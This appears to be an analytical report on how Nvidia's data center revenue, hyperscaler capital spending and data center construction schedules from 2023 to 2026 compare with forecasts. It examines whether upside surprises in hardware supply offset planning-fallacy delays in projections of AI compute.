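# Upside surprises in AI hardware supply, 2023 to 2025, and whether they offset planning-fallacy discounts on compute projections

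## The two kinds of forecast error and the path from order to running computer

On 24 May 2023 NVIDIA, the largest designer of chips for artificial intelligence, forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter ending that July (NVIDIA, 2023). Financial analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *The ‘jaw dropping’ guidance heard around the world* (2023).

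Nvidia's data center sales, the largest cloud companies' spending and the output of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's processors) continued to exceed forecasts through 2025. This is puzzling because AI data centers are large projects, which usually finish late and over budget. Anyone estimating how much AI computing power will exist in 2028 has to account for both hardware forecasts that were too low and construction schedules that were too optimistic.

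Such an estimate is a compute projection, a forecast of how much AI computing power will exist, or go into training, at a future date. Forecasts of AI ability often rest on one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It assumes that growth in this length will keep its past ratio to growth in compute, and estimates how much later AI would reach various milestones if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly from about 2028. The compute path comes from OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending, so errors in those forecasts would also make the milestone dates wrong.

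### Why plans run late

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner or cheaper than similar past projects did. Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that they published as an article in 1979. They attributed it to planners thinking about the particular job and its parts while neglecting what they know about how long such jobs usually take. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

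They recommended asking how long such projects usually take. They also warned against the easier fix of adding a "slippage factor" to the plan. They thought this rarely adds enough time, because the planner starts from the original date and stays too close to it.

Kahneman and Tversky did not measure the size of the delay, but Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) did in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5 days, leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their own best estimate. Students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), which suggests that a schedule can be corrected rather than thrown away.

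In another experiment in the same paper, Buehler and colleagues asked outside observers to predict when someone else would finish a computer assignment. On average, the students' predictions for their own work were 1.3 days too early, and the observers' predictions were 1.7 days too late. So the planning fallacy applies to people who forecast their own work. It gives no reason to expect a bank analyst to overestimate Nvidia's sales, and an analyst who underestimates them doesn't contradict it.

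*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reviews earlier experiments and finds that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the error, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. The incentives of companies racing to open AI data centers are much closer to being paid for speed.

### Reference classes and the slippage discount

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's remedy into a procedure for public works. Reference-class forecasting, as Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets it out, has three steps:

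1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, without trying to guess what in particular will go wrong.

Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost 44.7% more than forecast on average. He derived "uplifts" for new budgets from the whole distribution of overruns. A rail planner who accepts an even chance of an overrun should add 40%, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 57%. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only if the managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the people who planned the projects in the reference class.

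He also separates honest optimism from deliberate understatement by promoters competing for funds. The distinction applies to data centers too. In *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a white paper from Oxford's Smith School and the brokerage Marex, Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) argue that some companies announce large plans partly to intimidate rivals, reassure investors or win government incentives. A reference class corrects for both causes of error because it is based only on outcomes.

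A slippage discount applies the same idea to a compute projection. The forecaster adds the delay seen in similar projects, then works out how much less computing power will be available at the original date. Flyvbjerg's uplifts cover costs, so the delay estimate has to come from elsewhere. Atif Ansar, the white paper's lead author, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centers run late, by 34% on average. At that rate, a 24-month build takes about 32 months. Ansar co-founded a company that sells scheduling software. He also gives an average without a distribution, so a forecaster can't use the figure to choose a level of risk as a British rail planner can. Ansar's average is still a better central guess than assuming no delay.

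The next step is to convert eight months into computing power, usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates H100e in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and chips in real use can fall short of those rates.

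In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the largest single data center to reach 1.1 million H100e that July, and a site called Goodnight to raise the record to 2.0 million in October 2027. If the first arrives on time but every later site slips by eight months, Goodnight opens in June 2028. The record in October 2027 is then still 1.1 million, 45% below the projection.

If compute grows smoothly and doubles every *T* months, a delay of *d* months leaves a fraction 2^(−*d*/*T*) of the projected amount at any given date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, an eight-month delay leaves 45% of the projection and a three-month delay leaves 74%. A three-month delay is realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report,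 based on satellite analysis, that major projects due in 2026 will miss their dates by more than three months, though the companies deny it.

### From order to operating compute

Several steps separate a budget from a working computer. A cloud company sets its budget and orders chips or complete servers. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, which takes months, and then joins them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. The HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers mount the packages on boards and fill racks with them. Meanwhile, a developer puts up a building and secures power for it. The chips count as operating compute once they are installed, powered and running.

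Outsiders see each step through a different published figure. The figure for the budget is capital expenditure, or capex, the money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Guidance is a company's own published forecast of its revenue or spending. Most attention goes to the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers, but definitions of the group vary. It always includes Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and Epoch AI also counts Oracle in its capex totals. NVIDIA uses "Hyperscale" for a wider group, the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies.

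| Step | Published figure | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Hyperscalers' capex guidance, then reported capex | Guidance ahead of the spending; the actual figure some weeks after each quarter |
| Chip order | No direct figure; Nvidia's revenue guidance comes closest | About two months before the quarter ends |
| Wafers, packaging, memory | TSMC's monthly sales; quarterly reports from TSMC and the memory makers | About ten days after the month; some weeks after the quarter |
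| Server assembly | Monthly sales of Taiwanese server makers | About ten days after the month |
| Chip delivery | Nvidia's data-center revenue; Epoch AI's estimates in H100e | About a month after the quarter; the estimates later |
| Building and power | Permits and satellite images | At irregular intervals during construction |
| Switch-on | Company statements, checked against images | Irregularly, and sometimes before the fact |

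Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 ended on 28 January 2024 and fell almost entirely in 2023. The $11 billion forecast of May 2023 was for the second quarter of fiscal 2024. Nvidia reports results about a month after a quarter ends, as it did on 25 February 2026 for the quarter that ended on 25 January (NVIDIA, 2026). Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong when sales are growing.

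Delivery is the best-measured step, but the amount of compute delivered is still an estimate. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two from bottom to top. The estimates count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. Nvidia's revenue figures also don't show where the chips went. In the *Segment Information* note of its annual report, Nvidia groups sales by the location of the customer's headquarters and cautions that the end customer and shipping address may be elsewhere.

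Buildings and power take longer. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) estimates 18 to 36 months to construct a data center and 5 to 10 years for work on the grid. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) gives one to two years for a large data center in a region short of energy, and four to eight for a new transmission line. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so they can't all be waiting for new lines. Some operators bring their own gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries. Others wait, and Ansar and colleagues describe finished halls that stood idle for months because they lacked transformers and substation upgrades. The chips meant for such a hall may already be counted in every earlier row of the table.

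The last step is the hardest to see from outside. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026). In March 2025 the target was 100 megawatts by the end of the year. In September an executive described the first 50-megawatt building as nearly delivered. A satellite image from 15 December showed crews still installing chillers for half of that building, and SemiAnalysis estimated that roughly 25 megawatts were running.

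Systematic public tracking of this kind is recent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced its database of satellite and permit evidence only in November of that year. For nearly all of 2023 to 2025, outsiders therefore had prompt, regular dollar figures but very patchy figures for operating compute. The famous surprises of those years were in the dollar figures.

### Measuring a surprise

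An upside surprise is an outcome that exceeds a forecast recorded beforehand. Its size is the actual figure divided by the forecast, so 1.10 means the outcome was 10% above the forecast. A ratio below one is a shortfall.

Nvidia's $11 billion guidance in May 2023 and the analysts' $7.2 billion consensus were both forecasts, so the gap between them was not yet a surprise in this sense. A consensus is the average or median of analysts' forecasts at a given date. The guidance was 1.53 times the consensus, so whatever Nvidia earned that quarter, its surprise against the consensus had to be 1.53 times its surprise against its own guidance. The size of a "beat" therefore depends on whose forecast is used and on the date of that forecast, since analysts revise their numbers within days of new guidance.

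Much of the disagreement over late data centers comes from not specifying whose forecast is being judged. As many as half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could face delays, according to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, summarised in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that in six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build and rent out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and its stability doesn't show that it is accurate. But it is compatible with Sightline's finding, because Sightline was testing developers' announcements, while SemiAnalysis had placed the speculative projects in 2028 or later from the start. A slippage discount therefore makes sense for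 the announcements, but applying it to the SemiAnalysis forecast would count many of the same delays twice.

The unit of a forecast matters because revenue, chip shipments and power capacity can diverge. Revenue can beat a forecast because Nvidia sold more chips or because it charged more for each one. Chip shipments can beat a forecast while the megawatts to run them fall short, so both kinds of error occur at once, in different units. Whether they cancel depends on how much each one changes the amount of operating compute.

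The forecasts also cover different horizons. Nvidia issues its guidance with about two months of the quarter left, while compute projections look years ahead. Small quarterly beats don't add up to a large long-range beat, because each new guidance starts from the latest sales. A company that always guides 2% low will have a surprise of 1.02 every quarter, whether its revenue is flat or doubling every year.

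Comparing different time periods can also create an apparent shortfall. Ansar and colleagues compare delivered with expected capacity in four markets and find ratios between 38% and 70%. The 52% for Europe's main markets comes from dividing nine months of deliveries by what looks like a full year's forecast. At the same pace, twelve months would give about 70%. The 38% for Asia-Pacific comes from dividing the capacity that opened in 2024 by the yearly average of a projection running to 2030. If the projected growth speeds up over time, the first year would fall below that average even with every project on schedule.

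## Nvidia's data-center revenue against guidance and consensus

Nvidia's revenue fell 13% from a year earlier to $7.19 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023, because sales of gaming chips, once its largest business, dropped 38% (Nvidia, 2023). Data center revenue reached a record $4.28 billion. Analysts had expected about $3.9 billion from data centers and $6.52 billion overall (Neagle, 2023), so Nvidia beat both estimates by about 10%. It beat the gaming estimate by 13%. The Associated Press (2023) gives almost the same consensus for total revenue, $6.51 billion, based on twelve analysts.

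The surprise was the $11 billion guidance for the next quarter, which implied 53% growth in three months when analysts had expected almost none. Neagle reports that analysts at the brokerage Rosenblatt wrote that they had seen nothing like it in more than 15 years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that demand for generative AI let the company see its data center sales a few quarters ahead, and that it had bought substantially more supply for the second half of the year. Analysts had to guess at the orders and supply contracts that Nvidia already knew.

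Even so, the guidance was much too low. On 23 August 2023 Nvidia reported revenue of $13.51 billion, 1.23 times the guidance. Data centers brought in $10.32 billion of that, 2.4 times as much as in the previous quarter. By then analysts had raised their consensus for total revenue to $11.2 billion, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2024 earnings results crush revenue & EPS estimates* (2023). Actual revenue was 1.21 times that figure and 1.89 times the $7.15 billion analysts had expected before the guidance came out.

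### Twelve quarters of surprises

The table covers the quarters from April 2023 to January 2026, in billions of dollars. The actual figures come from Nvidia, including its quarterly revenue slides. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | Analysts' estimate | Surprise | Total revenue | Nvidia's guidance | Consensus | Surprise against guidance | Surprise against consensus |
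|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | 4.28 | 3.9 | +9.7% | 7.19 | – | 6.52 | – | +10.3% |
| Jul 2023 | 10.32 | – | – | 13.51 | 11.0 | 11.2 | +22.8% | +20.6% |
| Oct 2023 | 14.51 | 12.82 | +13.2% | 18.12 | 16.0 | 16.18 | +13.3% | +12.0% |
| Jan 2024 | 18.4 | 16.9 | +8.9% | 22.1 | 20.0 | 20.5 | +10.5% | +7.8% |
| Apr 2024 | 22.56 | 21.2 | +6.4% | 26.04 | 24.0 | 24.7 | +8.5% | +5.4% |
| Jul 2024 | 26.27 | 25.0 | +5.1% | 30.04 | 28.0 | 28.7 | +7.3% | +4.7% |
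| Oct 2024 | 30.77 | 29.0 | +6.1% | 35.08 | 32.5 | 33.1 | +7.9% | +6.0% |
| Jan 2025 | 35.58 | 34.0 | +4.6% | 39.33 | 37.5 | – | +4.9% | – |
| Apr 2025 | 39.11 | 39.1 | 0.0% | 44.06 | 43.0 | 43.31 | +2.5% | +1.7% |
| Jul 2025 | 41.10 | 41.3 | −0.5% | 46.74 | 45.0 | 46.4 | +3.9% | +0.7% |
| Oct 2025 | 51.22 | – | – | 57.01 | – | – | – | – |
| Jan 2026 | 62.31 | 60.1 | +3.7% | 68.13 | – | – | – | – |

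The surprises shrank steadily in percentage terms but much less in dollars. Nvidia beat its guidance by $2.5 billion in the July 2023 quarter, by $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion in each of the next five quarters, and by $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion in the three after that. Revenue more than tripled over the period, so a beat of about $2 billion became a small percentage.

All nine guidance figures in the table were too low by at least 2.5%. If guidance were as likely to be too high as too low, and each quarter were independent, nine in a row would be too low about once in 512 tries. Nvidia's guidance makes more sense as a number the company is confident of beating than as its central forecast.

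The consensus adds little information to Nvidia's guidance. In the eight quarters with both figures, it was between 0.7% and 3.1% above the guidance. Analysts evidently start from Nvidia's number and add a little, so the two surprise columns largely measure the same error. The estimates are also typically made after the sales have happened. Those from Visible Alpha, a part of S&P Global that collects analysts' models, usually date from the days before a report, several weeks after the quarter ends.

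Comparing each new guidance figure with the consensus for the same quarter better tests what analysts thought on their own. In August 2023 Nvidia guided to $16 billion when analysts expected $12.5 billion (King, 2023, *Nvidia's already skyrocketing shares soar another 8% after a blowout forecast*). The highest estimate was $15 billion, according to the broker XTB. The gap shrank as analysts learned what to expect from the next quarter, from 54% in May 2023 and 28% that August to about 4% in May 2024. It was about 2% in February 2025, when Nvidia guided to $43.0 billion, nearly $1 billion above expectations (S&P Global, 2025), and slightly negative in May 2025.

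The surprises are now small enough that the choice of consensus source matters. For the October 2023 quarter, XTB gives a consensus of $16.1 billion and SiliconANGLE (2023) gives $16.18 billion, a trivial difference compared with a $2 billion beat. In the January 2024 quarter, data center revenue beat consensus by nearly $1.5 billion, according to Visible Alpha's *Data Centers, Gaming, and AI* (2024). For the July 2024 quarter, Visible Alpha's *Nvidia's Q2 2025 Earnings Review* (2024) puts the data center consensus at $25.0 billion, while NBC Los Angeles (2024) quotes $25.24 billion from StreetAccount. Using StreetAccount's figure instead of Visible Alpha's lowers the surprise from 5.1% to 4.1%.

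A small error in forecasting the level of revenue can be a large error in forecasting its growth. In August 2024, Nvidia (2024) guided to revenue of $32.5 billion for the next quarter, 8% more than it had just reported, but revenue grew 17%. Over a year, the guided rate would compound to 37% and the actual rate to 86%. A quarter later, Nvidia's guidance of $37.5 billion, reproduced in WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Revenue Report*, implied growth of 7%, and revenue grew 12%. A compute projection that takes its growth rate from guidance will therefore rise too slowly, even though the guidance is never far wrong about the next quarter's revenue.

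### The China losses

US export controls caused the clearest disappointments, but Nvidia still beat its guidance after one round of them. In November 2023, it expected sales to the destinations covered by new rules to fall significantly and growth elsewhere to more than make up for the decline, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia sees Q4 sales of $20 billion*. It guided to $20.00 billion for that quarter and sold $22.1 billion.

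The April 2025 round of export controls hurt Nvidia more. The US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip, a scaled-down model for Chinese customers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia delivers another earnings and revenue beat on rampant data center growth* (2025) reports that Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and gave up about $15 billion of planned sales. The charges cut its gross margin from 71.3% to 61%. Total revenue for the quarter was still $44.06 billion, 1.7% above consensus, but Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter was $45.0 billion, below the $45.9 billion analysts expected. Nvidia estimated that lost H20 sales lowered that guidance by about $8.0 billion.

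Adding the $8 billion back to Nvidia's guidance would overstate the surprise, at 15% above consensus, because analysts had known about the licence requirement for weeks and had presumably already taken some Chinese sales out of their estimates.

Data center revenue was $41.10 billion for the quarter to July 2025, 0.5% below the $41.3 billion consensus in S&P Global's *Nvidia earnings preview* (2025). That shortfall is negligible, but individual estimates ranged from $39.7 billion to $47.5 billion, and the most optimistic analyst overestimated revenue by 16%.

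The H20 loss occurred because a government decision stopped the sale within weeks, although Nvidia had the stock and the customers. A slippage discount based on construction records does not account for this kind of risk.

### Forecasts made further ahead

Analysts' estimates for later quarters and years were much further off than their one-quarter estimates. In the next table, the months run from the date of the forecast to the end of the period it covers. Every row except the first shows data center revenue.

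| Date of forecast | Period | Months ahead | Forecast ($bn) | Actual ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | Quarter to Jul 2024 (total revenue) | 18 | 8.8 | 30.0 | 3.41 |
| Jan 2024 | Quarter to Oct 2024 | 9 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.48 |
| Jan 2024 | Quarter to Jan 2025 | 12 | 22.2 | 35.6 | 1.60 |
| Jan 2024 | Quarter to Apr 2025 | 15 | 21.6 | 39.1 | 1.81 |
| Late May 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | 8 | 104.7 | 115.2 | 1.10 |
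| 22 May 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | 20 | 130 | 193.7 | 1.49 |
| Late May 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | 20 | 144 | 193.7 | 1.35 |
| Jun 2025 | Quarter to Jan 2026 | 7 | 52.7 | 62.3 | 1.18 |
| Jun 2025 | Quarter to Apr 2026 | 10 | 53.8 | 75.2 | 1.40 |

The $8.8 billion forecast in the first row is probably for total revenue. Visible Alpha's *Nvidia's Q2 2025 Earnings Preview* (2024) describes a rise in expected data center revenue from $8.8 billion in January 2023 to $28.7 billion, but $28.7 billion is its consensus for total revenue. If the $8.8 billion was for data center revenue, the ratio is 3.0. Either way, the forecast predates the boom and is the worst of the set.

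The January 2024 estimates come from three later previews: Visible Alpha's *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2024), S&P Global (2025) and S&P Global's *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2025). The last of these describes the revision from $21.6 billion to $39.1 billion as "almost 50%", but those figures give an increase of 81%. One of its numbers may therefore be wrong, so the ratio of 1.81 is less certain than the two above it.

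Analysts' three estimates for successive quarters, $20.8 billion, $22.2 billion and $21.6 billion, implied that growth would stop. Instead, Nvidia passed $22.2 billion in the quarter to April 2024, nine months earlier than analysts had expected. They made the same mistake in June 2025. According to figures in Otto (2026), in *Nvidia earnings preview*, and Otto (2026), analysts then expected data center revenue to rise by 2% between the January and April quarters of 2026, but it rose by 21%.

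S&P Global (2024) records analysts' full-year estimates just before and after Nvidia's report of 22 May 2024. Analysts raised their forecast of fiscal 2025 data-center revenue by $6.5 billion to $104.7 billion, and actual revenue was 10% above the new forecast. The 10% figure understates the error because first-quarter revenue was already known. Over the remaining three quarters, revenue was 13% above the forecast.

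Fiscal 2026 was harder to forecast. Twenty months before the year ended, Nvidia reported a quarter in which data center revenue beat the estimate by 6%, and analysts raised their consensus for fiscal 2026 data center revenue by 11%, from $130 billion to $144 billion. Individual estimates ran from $119.5 billion to $189.9 billion. Actual revenue was $193.7 billion, so even the highest estimate was 2% too low, even though Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese business. Visible Alpha's *CES 2025* (2025) reports that by January 2025, a year before the fiscal year ended, estimates ran from $152.4 billion to $252.8 billion. The outcome fell well inside that range.

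These ratios shouldn't go straight into a model as a reference class. Three of them share one forecast date, and all of them concern a single company that people now study because it grew so fast. They also measure revenue, not compute. But they do show that Nvidia's quarterly beats greatly understate how wrong outsiders were about the company over the horizons that matter for compute projections.

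### Nvidia's results in 2026

In the quarter to April 2026, data center revenue was $75.2 billion, beating the consensus of $72.8 billion reported by Otto by 3.4%. Total revenue was $81.6 billion, 4.0% above the estimate of $78.5 billion. Data center revenue rose to $89.0 billion in the July quarter. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. Data centers now bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so the company's total guidance can be treated as data center guidance for most purposes.

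Longer-range forecasts have continued to be too low. In September 2025, the consensus forecast for Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2027 was $253.8 billion, according to S&P Global. Nvidia exceeded that in the first three quarters, with $271.9 billion. If it meets its revenue guidance for the fourth quarter and data centers keep their share of the total, data center revenue for the year will be about 1.55 times the forecast.

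That guidance is $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Any such sales would now add to the forecast. The guidance is 12% above the $115.8 billion just reported, partly because the quarter has an extra week. If revenue is spread evenly over the fourteen weeks, a normal thirteen would bring in about $121 billion, or growth of 4%. Given Nvidia's record, actual growth will probably be higher.

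Nvidia has also begun to forecast much further ahead. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company raised its outlook for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to about 75%. With fiscal 2027 revenue on course for roughly $424 billion, that implies about $740 billion in the year to January 2028. Nvidia's record of beating its quarterly guidance is poor evidence about whether it will reach this figure. Orders and supply are largely fixed when Nvidia sets quarterly guidance, whereas a 14-month forecast depends on chips its suppliers have yet to make and on customers having somewhere to put them. The planning fallacy applies when a company forecasts its own work this far ahead.

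Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These commitments put its own money behind the forecast and make it more credible, though Nvidia could still be wrong about demand.

### Whether the revenue shows independent demand

Nvidia has backed loans to AI startups that buy its chips, according to *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026). A chip maker's guarantee lets a startup borrow money for chips when lenders would otherwise refuse or charge more. The chip maker records the sale, but it owes the lender if the startup can't repay. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada that this circular flow makes underlying demand harder to assess. Kress herself reportedly questioned, in spring 2026, how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. On the November earnings call, she said that Nvidia would be "disciplined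 and selective in our support".

Sales to subsidised customers probably don't weaken the record of 2023 to 2025 much, because Nvidia had more buyers than chips for a good part of that time. In February 2024, Kress expected supply limits on the next generation of products because demand far exceeded supply, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's GPU boom continues, projects Q1 revenue of $24 billion*. Three months later, Nvidia expected the shortage to last into the following year. During a shortage, a chip that a subsidised customer doesn't buy goes to another customer, so revenue stays about the same.

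The growth also came mainly from large companies with other sources of cash. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google made up about 40% of Nvidia's sales in early 2024. Nvidia's slides split data center revenue into "Hyperscale" and a second group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Hyperscale supplied 79% of the growth between April 2024 and January 2026.

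The pattern changed in 2026. Data center revenue grew by $45.3 billion between the January and October quarters, and the second group accounted for 60% of that growth as its purchases rose from $20.1 billion to $47.5 billion. The AI clouds in this group include young companies that borrow heavily to buy chips, so if Nvidia's support is sustaining demand anywhere, it is most likely here. The split is only a rough guide, because many industrial and enterprise buyers need no help and some hyperscaler demand also depends on startups. SiliconANGLE, for example, attributes much of Microsoft's buying of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to its relationship with OpenAI.

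This financing matters for extrapolating compute growth but not for counting existing compute, since a chip bought with a guaranteed loan computes as fast as any other. If Nvidia becomes more selective about whom it supports, or a few supported borrowers default, sales to the second group could slow even if the hyperscalers keep buying. A forecaster should therefore put less weight on the 2026 growth rate than on the earlier one.

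The Wall Street Journal and then Reuters reported in November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia. Reuters said the investigation concerns the company's accounting practices, but Estrada writes that its precise focus was unclear as of 23 November. The SEC declined to comment, and Nvidia did not respond to Fortune. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and this one gives no basis for marking down the revenue figures in the tables above.

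Nvidia's reporting of sales in Singapore has also drawn scrutiny. Nvidia listed Singapore as a separate revenue location until mid-2025, then changed its method and stopped listing it. This matters more for estimating which country the chips are in than for estimating how many Nvidia sold.

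## Upward revisions of hyperscaler capital spending

Combined capital spending by hyperscalers, Nvidia's largest customers, fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which does not name the companies it counts. Yet Nvidia's data center revenue was 4.3 times as high in the quarter to January 2024 as in the quarter to April 2023. Capex rose sharply only afterwards, to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

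### How AI spending grew inside a flat budget

Meta's budget for 2023 shows how Nvidia could boom while its customers cut planned spending. In October 2022, Meta (2022) expected capex of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed substantially all of the growth to AI capacity. It soon lowered the top of that range to $37 billion. In February 2023, Meta (2023) cut the range to $30–33 billion because it was switching to a cheaper data center design that could hold both AI and ordinary servers. The company had cancelled several projects that used the old design and written off $1.34 billion of data center assets.

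In July 2023, two months after Nvidia's $11 billion guidance, Meta (2023) cut the range again, to $27–30 billion. It said it was saving money, particularly on non-AI servers, and that late projects and equipment deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024. Meta (2023) narrowed the range to $27–29 billion that October. The top of this range was 15% below the bottom of the original range.

Meta doesn't report spending on AI equipment separately, so its releases don't show how much AI spending grew. But its explanations all cite delays or cuts elsewhere. The delays also matter for the slippage question, because late projects shift capex from the planned year to the next.

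By a rough calculation, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google together paid Nvidia about $2.9 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $8.8 billion in the quarter to January 2024. This assumes they had the same 40% share of Nvidia's sales throughout 2023 as in early 2024. Vanguard's $154 billion averages $38.5 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's part of it would have risen from about 7% to 23%. The extra $6 billion a quarter would have had to come out of spending on ordinary servers, buildings and other equipment.

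A forecaster who used total capex as a guide to AI computing power would have expected a flat 2023. Growth within a fixed budget is limited, though. From 23% of capex, Nvidia's sales to these companies could rise at most another 4.3 times, and only if the companies stopped buying everything else. Further growth on the scale of 2024 and 2025 needed larger budgets.

### Meta's and Alphabet's plans

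Meta has the clearest record of spending forecasts among the hyperscalers because it publishes a range for the year and updates it in its quarterly releases. The table shows Meta's and Alphabet's plans in billions of dollars. The ratio is the outcome divided by the midpoint of the first plan, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Company and year | First plan | Later plans | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
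| Meta 2023 | 34–39 (Oct 2022) | 34–37 (by Feb 2023), 30–33 (Feb), 27–30 (Jul), 27–29 (Oct) | About 28 | 0.77 |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 (Oct 2023) | – | 39.2 | 1.21 |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 (Jan 2025) | 64–72 (Apr), 66–72 (Jul), 70–72 (Oct) | 72.2 | 1.16 |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 (Jan 2026) | 130–145 (by Oct), 135–145 (Oct) | Year not over | 1.12 so far |
| Alphabet 2025 | 75 (early 2025) | – | 91.5 | 1.22 |
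| Alphabet 2026 | – | 180–190 (Apr 2026), 195–205 (Jul) | Year not over | – |

The 2023 outcome is the midpoint of Meta's last range. The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026), and the ratio for 2026 uses the midpoint of the October range. Alphabet's total for 2025 comes from the quarterly figures and growth rates in Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

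Meta's ratio for 2024 isn't quite comparable with the later ones. The company gave its first range for 2024 in October 2023, fourteen months before the end of that year, and announced that it would in future wait for its fourth-quarter report. Its first ranges for 2025 and 2026 therefore came about eleven months before the end of each year. Some of the fall in the ratio from 1.21 to 1.16 may reflect this shorter horizon.

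The 2025 increases followed a spring in which many people expected cuts. Shih (2025), in *Early returns from earnings season reveals more data points*, describes talk of hyperscalers pulling back, prompted by reports that Amazon's cloud business was retreating from some commitments abroad. Amazon called this routine capacity management and kept its capex plan for the year. Alphabet repeated its $75 billion plan, and Meta raised its range to pay for more data centers. Alphabet ultimately spent 22% more than it had planned. Meta spent $72.22 billion, slightly above the $70–72 billion range that Meta (2025) gave with its third-quarter results.

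### What capex figures count

Companies define capex differently. Alphabet's headline figure covers only purchases of property and equipment. Meta also includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit. These repayments came to $2.5 billion in 2025, or 3.5% of Meta's total. Meta has also changed its method slightly. In 2022 it subtracted $245 million it received in connection with property and equipment, but its 2025 total has no such deduction.

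Microsoft's way of counting leases makes its quarterly capex more volatile, so a surprise can reflect when leased data centers were delivered. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported $21.4 billion, less than analysts expected, and Shih attributes the gap to the timing and delivery of data center leases. If a company counts the whole value of a $5 billion lease on delivery, a delay of a few weeks can move $5 billion from one quarter to the next, whereas the same delay barely changes the quarterly figure if the company counts repayments, as Meta does.

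Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its fiscal 2025 began in July 2024, six months before calendar 2025. If spending doubles every year, Microsoft's spending in a fiscal year is only 71% of its spending in the calendar year with the same number. Adding Microsoft's fiscal-year figure to the calendar-year figures of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta therefore understates the group's calendar-year spending when spending is rising.

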